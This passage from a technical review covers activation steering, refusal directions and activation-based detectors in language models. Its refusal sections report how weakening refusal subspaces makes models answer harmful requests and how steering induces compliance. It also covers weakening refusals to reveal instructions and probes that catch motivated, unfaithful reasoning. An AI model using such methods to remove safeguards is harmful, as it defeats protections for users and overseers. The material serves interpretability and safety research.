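| B | (0, 4) | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | (3, 4) | (1.5, 4) |

Token A does not move because it already lies far along the concept direction, while token B moves three units. The fixed coefficient has the same average strength, but it pushes A further than necessary and B only half as far as the contextual coefficient does. The contextual coefficient can also be negative. For example, an activation of (6, 0) would get −2, which moves it back.

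When $s = -v$, the coefficient is $b - v^\top h$, and every steered activation has a projection of exactly $b$ onto the concept direction. Other researchers have written rules of this kind by hand. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) moves each token's activation in proportion to how far it falls short of a decision boundary and leaves activations beyond the boundary alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use the context only to decide whether to steer. One rule in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, and steers weakly where they hardly differ. A learned sensing vector can respond to any linear feature of the activation, including features unrelated to the concept.

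Hsu and colleagues train $s_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on ten prompts, each paired with a completion that shows the desired behaviour. They run the steered model on each pair and minimize

$$-\sum_t \log p_{\text{steered}}\big(y_t \mid \text{prompt},\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big),$$

where $y_t$ is token $t$ of the completion. The language model's weights and the concept directions don't change. Unlike fitting an RFM, this step does require differentiating the language model. Training makes at most eight passes through the ten pairs, and ten further pairs decide which version to keep, so the method really uses twenty. It took about three minutes on both the 8-billion and the 70-billion Llama models. This is a large saving over the search for a fixed coefficient, though that search generated its answers one at a time and could probably have been faster.

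For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method trains about 131,000 numbers, compared with one for ordinary steering. Ten examples are few for learning that many numbers, and the method is closer to fine-tuning than its name suggests.

### Eleven tasks

Hsu and colleagues tested three Llama models and one Qwen model. In most of the tasks, the prompt omits a request or makes the opposite one, and steering has to supply the missing behaviour:

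- solve a school maths problem step by step, although the prompt asks for the final answer only;
- answer a multiple-choice question correctly, although the prompt asks for a convincing wrong answer;
- use elaborate vocabulary, although the prompt asks for childlike words;
- answer without repeating a sentence over and over, although the prompt asks for repetition;
- solve a programming problem in C++;
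- translate a quotation into both Chinese and French;
- rewrite a negative film review as a positive one;
- summarize a social media post in a sentence or two, in its author's voice;
- follow an instruction that lacks the usual chat template;
- refuse toxic requests;
- comply with harmful requests.

Each task has 50 test prompts. A short program marks the maths and multiple-choice answers, and a judge model (GPT-5 mini in the revised version of November 2026) scores the rest as 0, ½ or 1. The judge reads the C++ programs but doesn't run them, so those scores are less reliable than they would be with test cases.

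### Three directions, two ways of setting the strength

The averages over all 11 tasks and four models are:

| Direction | Fixed coefficient | Contextual coefficient | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 66.2% | 79.3% | 13.1 |
| Logistic regression | 68.0% | 76.1% | 8.1 |
| Difference of means | 66.6% | 76.4% | 9.8 |

The RFM direction leads difference of means by 2.9 points and logistic regression by 3.2 when the coefficient is set from the context, but it has no lead when the coefficient is fixed. Anyone using these tasks to choose a method would do better to start with how to set the coefficient, because even difference of means with a contextual coefficient scores 10 points higher than RFM with a fixed one.

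The RFM seems more likely than not to have a small advantage, but its 3-point lead may not hold on every set of tasks. If every answer were independent and either right or wrong, the standard error of the gap between two of these averages would be about 1.2 points, less than half the lead. But the four models presumably answer many of the same prompts, so the results are less independent, and a different choice of ten training pairs would add further variation. The search over settings was again larger for the RFM, with 120 combinations at each layer against four penalties for logistic regression. An independent replication would be valuable because three of the four researchers helped develop the RFM approach.

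The gain from contextual strength is much larger than the gap between directions. As a control, Hsu and colleagues also trained fixed coefficients for the RFM direction on the same completions. A single trained coefficient for the whole model averaged 43.8%, and separate coefficients for each layer averaged 48.8%, both well below the 66% from trying 20 values. Access to the completions therefore doesn't explain the gain. The control is somewhat unfair, though. Separate coefficients for each layer can all be set to the same value, so they should be able to match the best single coefficient found by trying 20 values. They scored 17 points lower, which suggests that training stopped too early or used the wrong objective.

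### Where varying the strength helps

With the RFM direction, contextual strength scored higher than a fixed coefficient in 35 of the 44 combinations of task and model. Some of the differences were very large. On the maths task, the Qwen model answered 32% of the questions correctly without steering, 30% with a fixed coefficient and 88% with a contextual one. On the repetition task, its score rose from 10% to 96%. These two tasks account for 13 of the 21 points that Qwen gained on average.

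For elaborate vocabulary, however, a fixed coefficient scored higher on all three Llama models, by 6 to 19 points. It also scored 21 points higher on summaries with the 8-billion-parameter model. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a gap on one task is around 8 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

The pattern plausibly arises because the tasks need steering at different times. An elaborate style should be present in every sentence, which suits a constant steering strength. Solving a maths problem requires strong steering at the start, when the model would otherwise give only a number, and perhaps very little during the arithmetic.

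Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, provide independent evidence that fits this explanation. They measured how much an instruction in the prompt changes each token's activation, and found that some activations change a lot and others hardly at all. They then trained a function to reproduce these changes. Its formula is much like that of Hsu and colleagues, except that the strength can't be negative and the direction is trained too.

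For personality traits such as sycophancy, the methods were compared at the level of coherence that prompting achieves. With one layer steered, the average trait score over three models was 52 with constant strength and 67 with token-specific strength. With every layer steered, the scores were 90 and 91. For instructions about the format of an answer, token-specific strength helped even with every layer steered, raising average accuracy over four models from 55% to 68%. So constant strength seems adequate for a persona if it acts at all layers, but less adequate when the behaviour belongs in particular places in the answer.

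Setting the strength from the context also makes it possible to steer towards different behaviours in different parts of one answer, which Hsu and colleagues call selective steering. A constant coefficient can't do this because it applies every direction throughout the answer.

### Random directions can steer too

Hsu and colleagues also replaced the concept direction with random directions and with single neurons, and found that contextual steering sometimes still worked. Let $g$ be the gradient of the desired token's log-probability with respect to an activation. A small step of size $c$ along $v$ changes that log-probability by about $c\,g^\top v$. If $v$ is a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions, the magnitude of $g^\top v$ is typically about 1/64 of the length of $g$. The sign of $g^\top v$ varies from token to token, so a constant coefficient helps at some tokens and hurts at others.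 A sensing vector can be trained to make the coefficient's sign match that of $g^\top v$, and the small effects can then add up over 32 layers.

High accuracy under contextual steering is therefore weaker evidence that a direction represents the concept than the same accuracy under a fixed coefficient. Contextual steering also makes the three-way comparison harder to interpret. If the sensing vectors can partly make up for a poor direction, a 3-point gap could understate how much the directions differ in quality. But the fixed-coefficient results, which don't have this problem, show no advantage for the RFM.

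### Comparison with LoRA and ReFT

One could also fine-tune the model on the ten completions. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weight matrices, and ReFT trains small changes to its activations. The *rank* is the number of directions each change can use. At rank one, ReFT is very similar to contextual steering, because both add one vector per layer with a strength that depends on the activation. The main difference is that ReFT learns the vector from the ten completions, whereas contextual steering takes it from the labelled prompts.

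In the task of complying with harmful requests, the training completions contained only the beginning of an answer. LoRA and ReFT scored at most 2% on this task, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to the incomplete answers. The averages below exclude this task.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual steering, RFM direction | 58.3% | 83.5% | 88.4% | 86.3% | 79.1% |
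| Fixed steering, RFM direction | 52.5% | 74.6% | 75.1% | 64.0% | 66.6% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 62.4% | 82.9% | 77.9% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 67.9% | 76.4% | 81.6% | 84.2% | 77.5% |
| ReFT, rank 1 | 65.1% | 73.7% | 84.9% | 76.8% | 75.1% |
| Prompt that invites the behaviour | 55.9% | 79.1% | 84.8% | 86.8% | 76.7% |

Contextual steering has the highest mean, but LoRA with rank 4 is less than 2 points behind, and both fine-tuning methods do better on the smallest model. Rank-one LoRA and ReFT used the same learning rate as the sensing vectors for every model and task, so their settings may not have been optimal. The results suggest that contextual steering is competitive with fine-tuning when there are only ten examples. More examples would probably favour fine-tuning, which can fit them more flexibly.

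Prompting also does well. The toxic-request task has no added instruction to refuse, so it isn't a fair test of prompting. The other nine tasks average 79.2% with a suitable prompt and 77.4% with contextual steering, so someone who can write the prompt has little reason to steer on them. Steering is much more useful for the harmful requests, where prompting scored 4–13% and contextual steering scored 65–88%.

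### Effects on other tasks

To see what steering does to unrelated abilities, Hsu and colleagues steered each model towards one task and tested it on all 11, this time with prompts that asked for the right behaviour. These are the average changes in accuracy over the four models, in percentage points:

| Steered towards | Contextual | Fixed | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step maths | −3.1 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −6.9 |
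| Refusing toxic requests | −13.4 | −5.4 | −19.6 | −27.3 |
| Complying with harmful requests | −8.7 | −2.4 | −58.9 | −53.0 |

Contextual steering did less damage than fine-tuning in most cases, but on the two safety tasks it did more damage than steering with a fixed coefficient. Some scores also fell much further than the averages suggest. When contextual steering made the 70-billion-parameter Llama model refuse toxic requests, the model's accuracy fell by 88 points on multiple-choice questions and by 85 on translation. Steering the 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests lowered its maths score by 82 points.

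These failures make sense because ten prompts from one task contain little information about the right strength for a translation request, and nothing in the formula keeps the coefficient near zero on unfamiliar text. Adding ordinary prompts with their normal answers to the training set might fix much of this. Until someone tests that, leaving a sensing vector on for all of a model's traffic would be risky. The very large losses for LoRA and ReFT in the last row probably reflect the incomplete completions again, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

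### Detecting concepts with fine-tuned directions

Contextual steering uses a direction that can also be used to detect the concept. Hsu and colleagues compared the RFM directions with the vectors that rank-one LoRA and ReFT learned. For each layer, they projected the last token's activation onto the direction and fitted a linear regression to predict whether the prompt had the concept. Averaged over layers, tasks and models, accuracy was 95% for the RFM, 72% for LoRA and 70% for ReFT, compared with about 50% for guessing. At each method's best layer, accuracy was 99%, 94% and 93%, respectively.

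This result is unsurprising, because an RFM is trained on detection labels and the fine-tuned vectors are not. Probes trained on the same labels should have the same advantage. Detection is also easy in most of the tasks, because the two groups of prompts differ in a fixed phrase such as "in Python" or "in C++". The exceptions are toxic and harmful requests, where the prompts differ in content. On those tasks, the RFM directions averaged 79–92% over layers, depending on the task and model, and the fine-tuned vectors averaged 54–69%.

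The fine-tuned directions are nearly perpendicular to the RFM direction. Their average absolute cosine similarity with it was between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with about 0.012 for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Such vectors can therefore produce similar behaviour, provided that training sets their strength token by token.

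## Refusal: one direction or several

Very different vectors can produce similar behaviour, so finding one direction that works doesn't rule out others. Researchers have studied this most closely for refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline certain requests, usually harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported that the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts was enough to control refusal. Weakening this direction, or the others that later studies found, weakens refusal, while strengthening it makes a model decline harmless requests too.

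Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, disputed that only one direction controls refusal. They searched for directions using the language model's gradients instead of comparing activations, and found *cones* of up to five dimensions in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A cone consists of a few perpendicular directions and all their mixtures with non-negative weights, and every mixture in these cones controls refusal.

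Both findings can be true. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) defines a behaviour's dimensionality as the smallest number of directions needed to reliably induce and suppress it. By this standard, refusal from safety training is one-dimensional, even though several distinct directions each work about equally well. For refusal in general contexts, even five directions were not enough.

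### Why the AGOP suits the question

Difference of means and linear probes each return one vector, even when several directions matter. The AGOP instead has many eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each measures how steep the predictor is in that direction.

Suppose a model refuses when a request has either of two properties, $x_1$ (it endangers someone) or $x_2$ (it violates someone's privacy), each coded as 0 or 1. The predictor $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ reproduces this rule, and its gradient is $(1-x_2,\;1-x_1)$:

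| Request | $f$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) |

If the four cases are equally common, the AGOP is

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 0.75 for the direction $(1,1)$ and 0.25 for $(1,-1)$. The difference of means also points along $(1,1)$, but it gives no sign that a second direction matters.

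The eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two properties, not the properties themselves, because eigenvectors of an AGOP are always perpendicular and the first one captures whatever the properties share. The second would be a poor steering vector, since adding it to a harmless request raises one property and lowers the other, which at first leaves $f$ unchanged. To find the separate causes of refusal, one would have to search within the plane that the eigenvectors span.

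### Extracting a refusal subspace

Winninger applied this idea in July 2026, mainly to Qwen 3, a family of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The data are 720 pairs of prompts, split about evenly among English, French, Chinese and Japanese. Each pair has a harmful request and a harmless one with a similar topic and sentence structure. An RFM learns to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones at one layer, and the leading eigenvectors of its final matrix span the refusal subspace.

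To keep the algorithm stable, Winninger blends each new AGOP $\widehat M_{t+1}$ with the previous matrix:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,M_t + \gamma\,\widehat M_{t+1}.$$

The blending probably also helps preserve the weaker directions. Every gradient contains a factor of $M$, and the AGOP multiplies gradients together, so $M$ enters it twice. Suppose one direction has half the weight of the strongest and nothing else distinguishes the two. Without blending, it would have a quarter of the strongest's weight after one round, a sixteenth after two and 1/256 after three. With $\gamma = 0.5$, and the matrices scaled so that the largest weight stays at 1, it would still have about 0.16 after three rounds. This matters a great deal for the third or fifth eigenvector, though hardly at all for the top one.

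Winninger wanted the algorithm to find the number of dimensions by itself. The eigenvalues suggest a number, but in the experiments they didn't clearly match the directions' effects on behaviour. One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that the eigenvalues depend on the number of rounds and the amount of blending as well as on the language model. In practice, Winninger compared one, three and five directions to see how much of the refusal each set accounted for.

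### Speed and quality

The search for a cone took hours on the laptop, while the RFM took seconds. Winninger estimates that the search takes roughly $10^{18}$ operations. Most of the RFM's computation is running the language model on the prompts, which takes nearly $10^{15}$ operations for 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters. The RFM therefore needs roughly a thousandth as many operations as the search. It isn't faster than difference of means, the single-direction method, which needs the same run and almost no other computation.

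Winninger compared the methods by weakening the directions each one found and using judge models to count how many harmful test requests the model then answered in substance. The "topic clusters" method sorts the harmful prompts by topic, computes a difference of means for each topic and keeps the vectors that are least alike.

| Model | Difference of means | RFM, 1 direction | RFM, 5 directions | Cone, 5 directions | Topic clusters, 5 directions |
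|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 77% | 96% | 72% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 80% | 73% | 94% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 51% | 52% | 92% | 56% | 91% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7% | 20% | 73% | 34% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6% | 6% | 19% | not tested | 12% |

With one direction, the RFM does better than difference of means on two models, worse on one, and the same on two. Its advantage comes from the additional eigenvectors, which difference of means can't provide. This is a better argument for the gradient outer product than most of the steering comparisons, which use only the top eigenvector.

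The margin over the other methods is less certain. Winninger ran the cone search on compressed models with their reasoning switched off, and trained it on different prompts. HarmBench supplied both the test requests and part of the pool of RFM training prompts, which could favour the RFM. Winninger regards measurement as the study's main weakness, and the two judge models agreed on only 84% of answers.

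A control with random directions tested whether weakening any five directions would disrupt refusal. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, weakening even ten random directions had no effect. In the smallest model, weakening random directions raised the share of answered requests from 22% to 45%, so part of the effect there is general disruption. Scores on a general-knowledge test mostly held up, apart from an unexplained drop in the largest model.

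These results still don't prove that refusal has several dimensions. Suppose it has only one, $r$, and the RFM's first eigenvector is an imperfect estimate with a cosine of 0.8 to $r$. Removing that eigenvector leaves $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ of $r$ in place. If the next two eigenvectors have cosines of 0.4 and 0.3 to $r$, removing all three leaves $\sqrt{1-0.64-0.16-0.09} \approx 0.33$. The effect on refusal would then grow with each added direction, even though refusal has only one. A fair test would search the subspace for its best single direction and compare that with the whole subspace. The cone method's one-dimensional version, which optimizes a direction for its effect on refusal, reached only 23% on the 8-billion-parameter model, which is some evidence against a single hidden direction.

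Steering the same model towards refusal gave less consistent results. The first eigenvector made it decline harmless requests. The second did so for some sentences but soon produced nonsense, and the remaining three had little or no effect. Winninger suspects either a mistake in the implementation or a misunderstanding of the subspace's shape. A more ordinary explanation, suggested by the two-property example, is that later eigenvectors may be contrasts between reasons for refusing, which the predictor uses but which don't cause refusal when added. They could also be left over from errors in estimating a single direction, or be noise.

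### Parts of refusal or topics of the prompts

The extra dimensions might reflect what the prompts are about. Because Winninger pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, the topic alone can't predict the label. But the shift from harmless to harmful may have a different direction for hacking than for drugs, or for French than for Chinese. The AGOP would then have several large eigenvalues even if the model had a single mechanism for refusing. The table makes this a serious possibility, since on Qwen 3 4B five directions taken from different topics did as well as five from the RFM. On the 8-billion-parameter model they did only half as well, so topics may not fully explain the extra dimensions.

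The labels add another ambiguity because they mark whether a request is harmful, not whether the model refused it. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so some of the subspace may encode harmfulness rather than refusal.

Two studies of different kinds of refusal show how much the measured similarity between refusal directions depends on the choice of prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine between two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled the topic much more tightly, using 213 sets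 of four prompts with the same subject and format. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, another asks for something it shouldn't provide, and each has a nearly identical counterpart that the model can answer. The two refusal directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

The studies compare different kinds of refusal, and Son and colleagues report the best layer, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the higher agreement fits the idea that unmatched topics and wording account for part of the angle. Small samples also widen the angle between estimated directions. If two estimates of the same direction each have a cosine of 0.7 with the true direction and their errors are independent, their cosine with each other is about 0.49.

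Some difference remained after the matching. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared component commits the model to refusing and that later layers specify the reason. Joad and colleagues reach a similar view from steering. At high strength, almost all of the 11 directions made the models decline most requests, including harmless ones, but the models gave different reasons. The main exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. The similarity in refusal rates means little because almost all of them were close to 100%. At moderate strength, the safety directions took effect sooner than the others.

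Joad and colleagues also tried to change the kind of refusal while keeping the topic. They had a language model rewrite the prompts used to compute a direction, for instance turning unsafe requests into requests on the same subject that were beyond the model's abilities. They then computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts and used it to steer Gemma towards refusal. In that example, refusals that cited the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewritings, three raised the intended kind of refusal by only 4 to 7 answers and two didn't raise it at all. These changes are measured against the unsteered model. Steering with the original direction would have been a better baseline, because any refusal direction might change the reasons a model gives.

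Weakening one kind of refusal without affecting another would be more direct evidence that refusal has separate parts. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's own instructions, and found that the two directions were about 75° apart. Weakening the components tied to harmful requests lowered refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left the other kind at 100%. Weakening the components tied to the model's instructions lowered refusals to reveal them to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. These results are consistent with separate parts, but each test used only 10 to 20 prompts, and the two kinds of refusal also differ in topic.

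A convincing experiment would find the directions using some topics and languages and test them on others. If an eigenvector represents privacy as a reason to refuse, it should affect privacy-based refusals about medicine, banking and schools, but not other refusals about the same subjects. If its effect depends on the subject instead, it is a topic feature.

Eigenvectors are perpendicular by construction, so their being perpendicular doesn't show that they represent refusal independently. Wollschläger and colleagues found that weakening one of two perpendicular refusal directions also reduced the other's presence in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter standard, *representational independence*, which requires that weakening either direction leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this standard,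 and these had a larger effect together than separately. It would be useful to apply the same standard to the RFM's eigenvectors.

### Refusal components in other steering vectors

A vector made for another purpose can contain part of the refusal direction. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) took the difference of means between unsafe and safe answers, which should point towards unsafe content. They paired similar activations from the two groups and trained a 16-unit sparse autoencoder on the differences. Some units corresponded to subjects such as hacking or explosives. Others made the model call a request illegal or leave out the details, the opposite of the vector's intended effect.

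Steering with the whole vector unexpectedly left compliance with harmful requests at or below its normal level in three of four combinations of model and layer. Removing a rejection component from the vector raised compliance substantially in one combination, slightly in two and not noticeably in the fourth. The vector seems to have mixed opposing influences, at least in some layers.

The components vary with the training sample and the number of units, so they aren't unique. More units give finer concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, which gives perpendicular directions, as the AGOP's eigenvectors do. Its components were about as consistent in their effects as the original ones but had different meanings. The number of dimensions found in a refusal subspace may also depend on the method.

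Steering a model for a harmless purpose can change its safety behaviour. Zou and colleagues had already found that a happiness vector made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that these effects can be predicted from the vector's direction. The more a steering vector points along the refusal direction, the less often attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeed, and they succeed more often when it points the other way. However, a small cosine with the refusal direction does not guarantee safety. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that a direction for a compliant persona strongly reduced refusal, although its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Anyone who steers a model for style or personality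 should therefore test its refusals directly, with the steering on.

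## Detecting hallucination, toxicity and motivated reasoning

Detection is less demanding than steering because a concept direction only has to predict whether the concept is present. It requires no steering coefficient, and because the texts come with labels, it usually requires no judge model either. This makes detection a cleaner way to compare RFMs with linear probes. In tests so far, the RFM's advantage has mostly been small, and linear probes have done better on some tasks.

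### Combining the layers

Beaglehole and colleagues build a detector in two stages. At each layer, they fit a predictor to the last token's activations and take one or more directions from it (the top eigenvectors for an RFM, the weights for a linear or logistic regression). They project each layer's activations onto that layer's directions and join the results into one list. They then train a second predictor, the *combiner*, to predict the label from this list. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, using two directions per layer reduces the last token's 131,072 activation values to 64.

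They fit the combiner on validation prompts because the predictor at every layer may fit its training prompts almost perfectly, in which case accuracy on those prompts wouldn't show which layers are reliable.

If the combiner is a linear regression, the final score is

$$s = b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{\ell,j}\; v_{\ell,j}^\top x_\ell ,$$

where $x_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $v_{\ell,j}$ is the $j$-th direction for that layer, and the combiner learns $b$ and the weights $w_{\ell,j}$. This score is a linear function of the activations even when the directions come from an RFM. The nonlinear predictor helps to choose the directions and then drops out, so the detector takes no more computation to run than a linear probe does. It becomes nonlinear only if the combiner is an RFM as well.

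### The 2025 benchmarks

Beaglehole and colleagues tested these detectors on seven tasks. Four concern hallucination: spotting false answers in HaluEval, applying the directions learned there to more general responses, finding passages with at least one error (FAVA), and sorting user queries into six types that tend to cause hallucinations (HaluEval-Wild). The other three are detecting harmful requests to AI agents (AgentHarm), toxic messages to chatbots (ToxicChat) and untruthful responses (TruthGen).

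The language model only reads texts that the benchmarks supply. Good results therefore show that a model's activations contain information about whether someone else's answer is false, but not that a detector would catch the model's own mistakes as it makes them.

On HaluEval with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was:

| Method | Best single layer | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 91.6% | 93.8% |
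| Linear regression | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 93.5% |

Each row uses the same method for the directions and the combiner. The RFM is the worst of the three methods with one layer and the best with all layers, where it leads logistic regression by 0.3 points. That lead is not much more than the variation between random splits of the data, which is about 0.2 points for each method.

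For harmful, toxic and untruthful content, the main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really have the concept) and recall (the share of texts with the concept that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Only about 7% of the ToxicChat messages are toxic, so a detector that never flags anything is right 93% of the time but has an F1 of 0. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, combined RFMs scored .751 on ToxicChat and combined linear regression scored .754. A smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this benchmark scored .772. On TruthGen, all the combined detectors for the 70-billion-parameter model scored between .898 and .907, so the choice of method made little difference.

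### More layers or a better direction?

In the benchmarks, the researchers vary both how they find the directions and how many layers they use. Averaging the published scores helps separate their effects. In the next table, the hallucination column covers three yes-or-no tasks on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The last column covers AgentHarm, ToxicChat and TruthGen on those two models and Llama 3.3 70B.

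| Directions from | Combiner | Hallucination (accuracy) | Harm, toxicity, untruth (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | none, best layer | 78.0% | .772 |
| RFM | linear regression | 80.8% | .802 |
| RFM | RFM | 81.2% | .785 |
| Linear regression | none, best layer | 76.0% | .762 |
| Linear regression | linear regression | 79.4% | .797 |
| Linear regression | RFM | 79.5% | .784 |
| Logistic regression | none, best layer | 73.1% | .736 |
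| Logistic regression | logistic regression | 77.8% | .776 |

Combining layers with a linear regression adds about 3 points on both kinds of task, whether the directions come from RFM or linear regression. With the layers combined this way, RFM directions score 1.4 points higher than linear regression directions on hallucination and half a point higher on the rest. Using an RFM to combine the layers instead makes little difference on hallucination and lowers the average F1. So most of the full method's improvement over a single-layer linear probe comes from using all the layers, which a linear probe can do too.

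Single-layer comparisons can be misleading, as the AgentHarm results show. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the best single-layer RFM had an F1 of .850 and linear regression had only .669, the RFM's largest lead over linear regression in these benchmarks. But when a linear regression combined the layers, the linear directions rose to .825 and the RFM directions barely changed, at .847. The linear directions must therefore have held nearly all the relevant information, and their low single-layer score probably reflects a bad choice of layer or penalty. Linear regression also did much better on the 8-billion-parameter model (.783) than on the larger one, which is suspicious. The published accuracies fit a test set of 352 prompts, so the remaining gap in accuracy, 84.1% against 83.0%, would be only four prompts.

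Combining layers can also lower scores. On HaluEval-Wild, the best single-layer RFM for the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 70.2%, but combining layers with a second RFM reduced this to 64.5%. This is likely due to a shortage of data, since the combiner had 192 inputs (six directions at each of 32 layers) and only 250 validation queries to learn from. The single-layer RFM beat linear regression by 1.6 points on this task, but each test split contained 50 queries and scores varied by more than 5 points between splits.

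Beaglehole and colleagues point out that, on Llama 3.1 8B, the best detector for every hallucination task included an RFM. But half of the eight combinations in the table include an RFM, so a win for one of them on any single task is weak evidence.

The paper also compares its detectors with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by asking it directly whether each text had the concept. GPT-4o reached 65% on HaluEval, far below the detectors. This comparison is now mostly of historical interest, and it was never a very good test of GPT-4o's abilities. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 53% and an F1 of .127. If half of the 352 prompts are harmful, those figures mean that it labeled only 13 prompts harmful, which suggests a problem with the question more than an inability to recognize harm. Its published scores for two different HaluEval tasks are also identical to the last digit, so one of them is probably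 a copying error.

### Motivated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this written reasoning can omit what determined the answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained RFMs to use a model's activations to detect one form of this omission. Belkin is one of the RFM's developers.

They asked three models multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. The models were Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Each model first answered the question on its own, and then answered it again with a hint towards one of the options, once for every option. The hint was either an expert's supposed opinion, an answer that the model had apparently already given, or a tag in the prompt naming the correct choice. Comparing the two answers gives the label:

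- *motivated*: the model switches to the hinted option;
- *resistant*: it keeps its original answer, which differs from the hint;
- *aligned*: the hint matches the answer it gave anyway.

For the expert and tag hints, the researchers removed cases where the written reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then trained probes at up to 16 layers on activations from just before the first word of reasoning and just after the last. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

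The baseline was GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. It received the hinted prompt, the full reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint, and rated from 0 to 1 how likely the hint was to have changed the answer. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen motivated case than to a randomly chosen case of the other kind, so guessing gives 0.5.

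The main task was to tell motivated answers from aligned ones. Probes applied after the reasoning did much better than GPT-5 nano on Qwen and Gemma and somewhat better on Llama. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano with the whole text. In a harder version of the pre-reasoning test, the probes had to tell motivated cases from both aligned and resistant ones, and their AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. These scores are high enough to choose which answers to review further, but too low to reject an answer automatically.

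Another experiment tested whether a probe could identify the hinted option at different points in the reasoning. On general-knowledge questions with an expert hint, a probe at layer 20 of Qwen identified it with 99% accuracy at the start. Midway through, accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it was back at 95% near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it settles on an answer, although its text never mentions the hint.

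These results support using activations alongside the written reasoning, but they are weaker evidence of how the two compare in general. The probes learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5 nano had none. Removing the responses that mentioned the hint also removed the cases that are easiest to catch from the text. A stronger monitor could also solve the question itself and check whether the hint is right. A model that usually answers correctly will mostly be aligned when the hint is right and motivated when it follows a wrong one, so the monitor could guess well without finding anything odd in the reasoning.

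A simpler detection method is to remove the hint and ask the model again. The researchers made the labels this way, and because the models always chose their most likely next token, repeating the process would reproduce the labels almost exactly. This method requires knowing where the hint is and generating a second answer. A probe would be most useful when nobody knows what is biasing the model, but that use is untested because each probe here was trained and tested on the same kind of hint and the same benchmark.

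Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained linear probes on the same activations. The RFM did better in most cases before the reasoning. After the reasoning, it did better on Qwen and Gemma, while linear probes worked better on Llama. The search over settings again favoured the RFM, because it covered 18 combinations for the RFM and only five penalties for the linear probes.

One RFM setting was whether to subtract the average gradient before computing the AGOP. Subtracting it leaves only the variation in gradients between prompts, which a linear predictor doesn't have. It would be useful to know how often this option was selected on the validation data, because frequent selection would be good evidence of nonlinear structure.

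### Environmental, social and governance content

Companies publish a lot of text about their environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices, and finance researchers want to measure how much of it concerns each subject. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, compared RFM directions with linear probes on this task and expected the RFM directions to do better. They used 2,000 sentences for each subject, which three experts had labelled as relevant or not. The largest of their four models was Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters.

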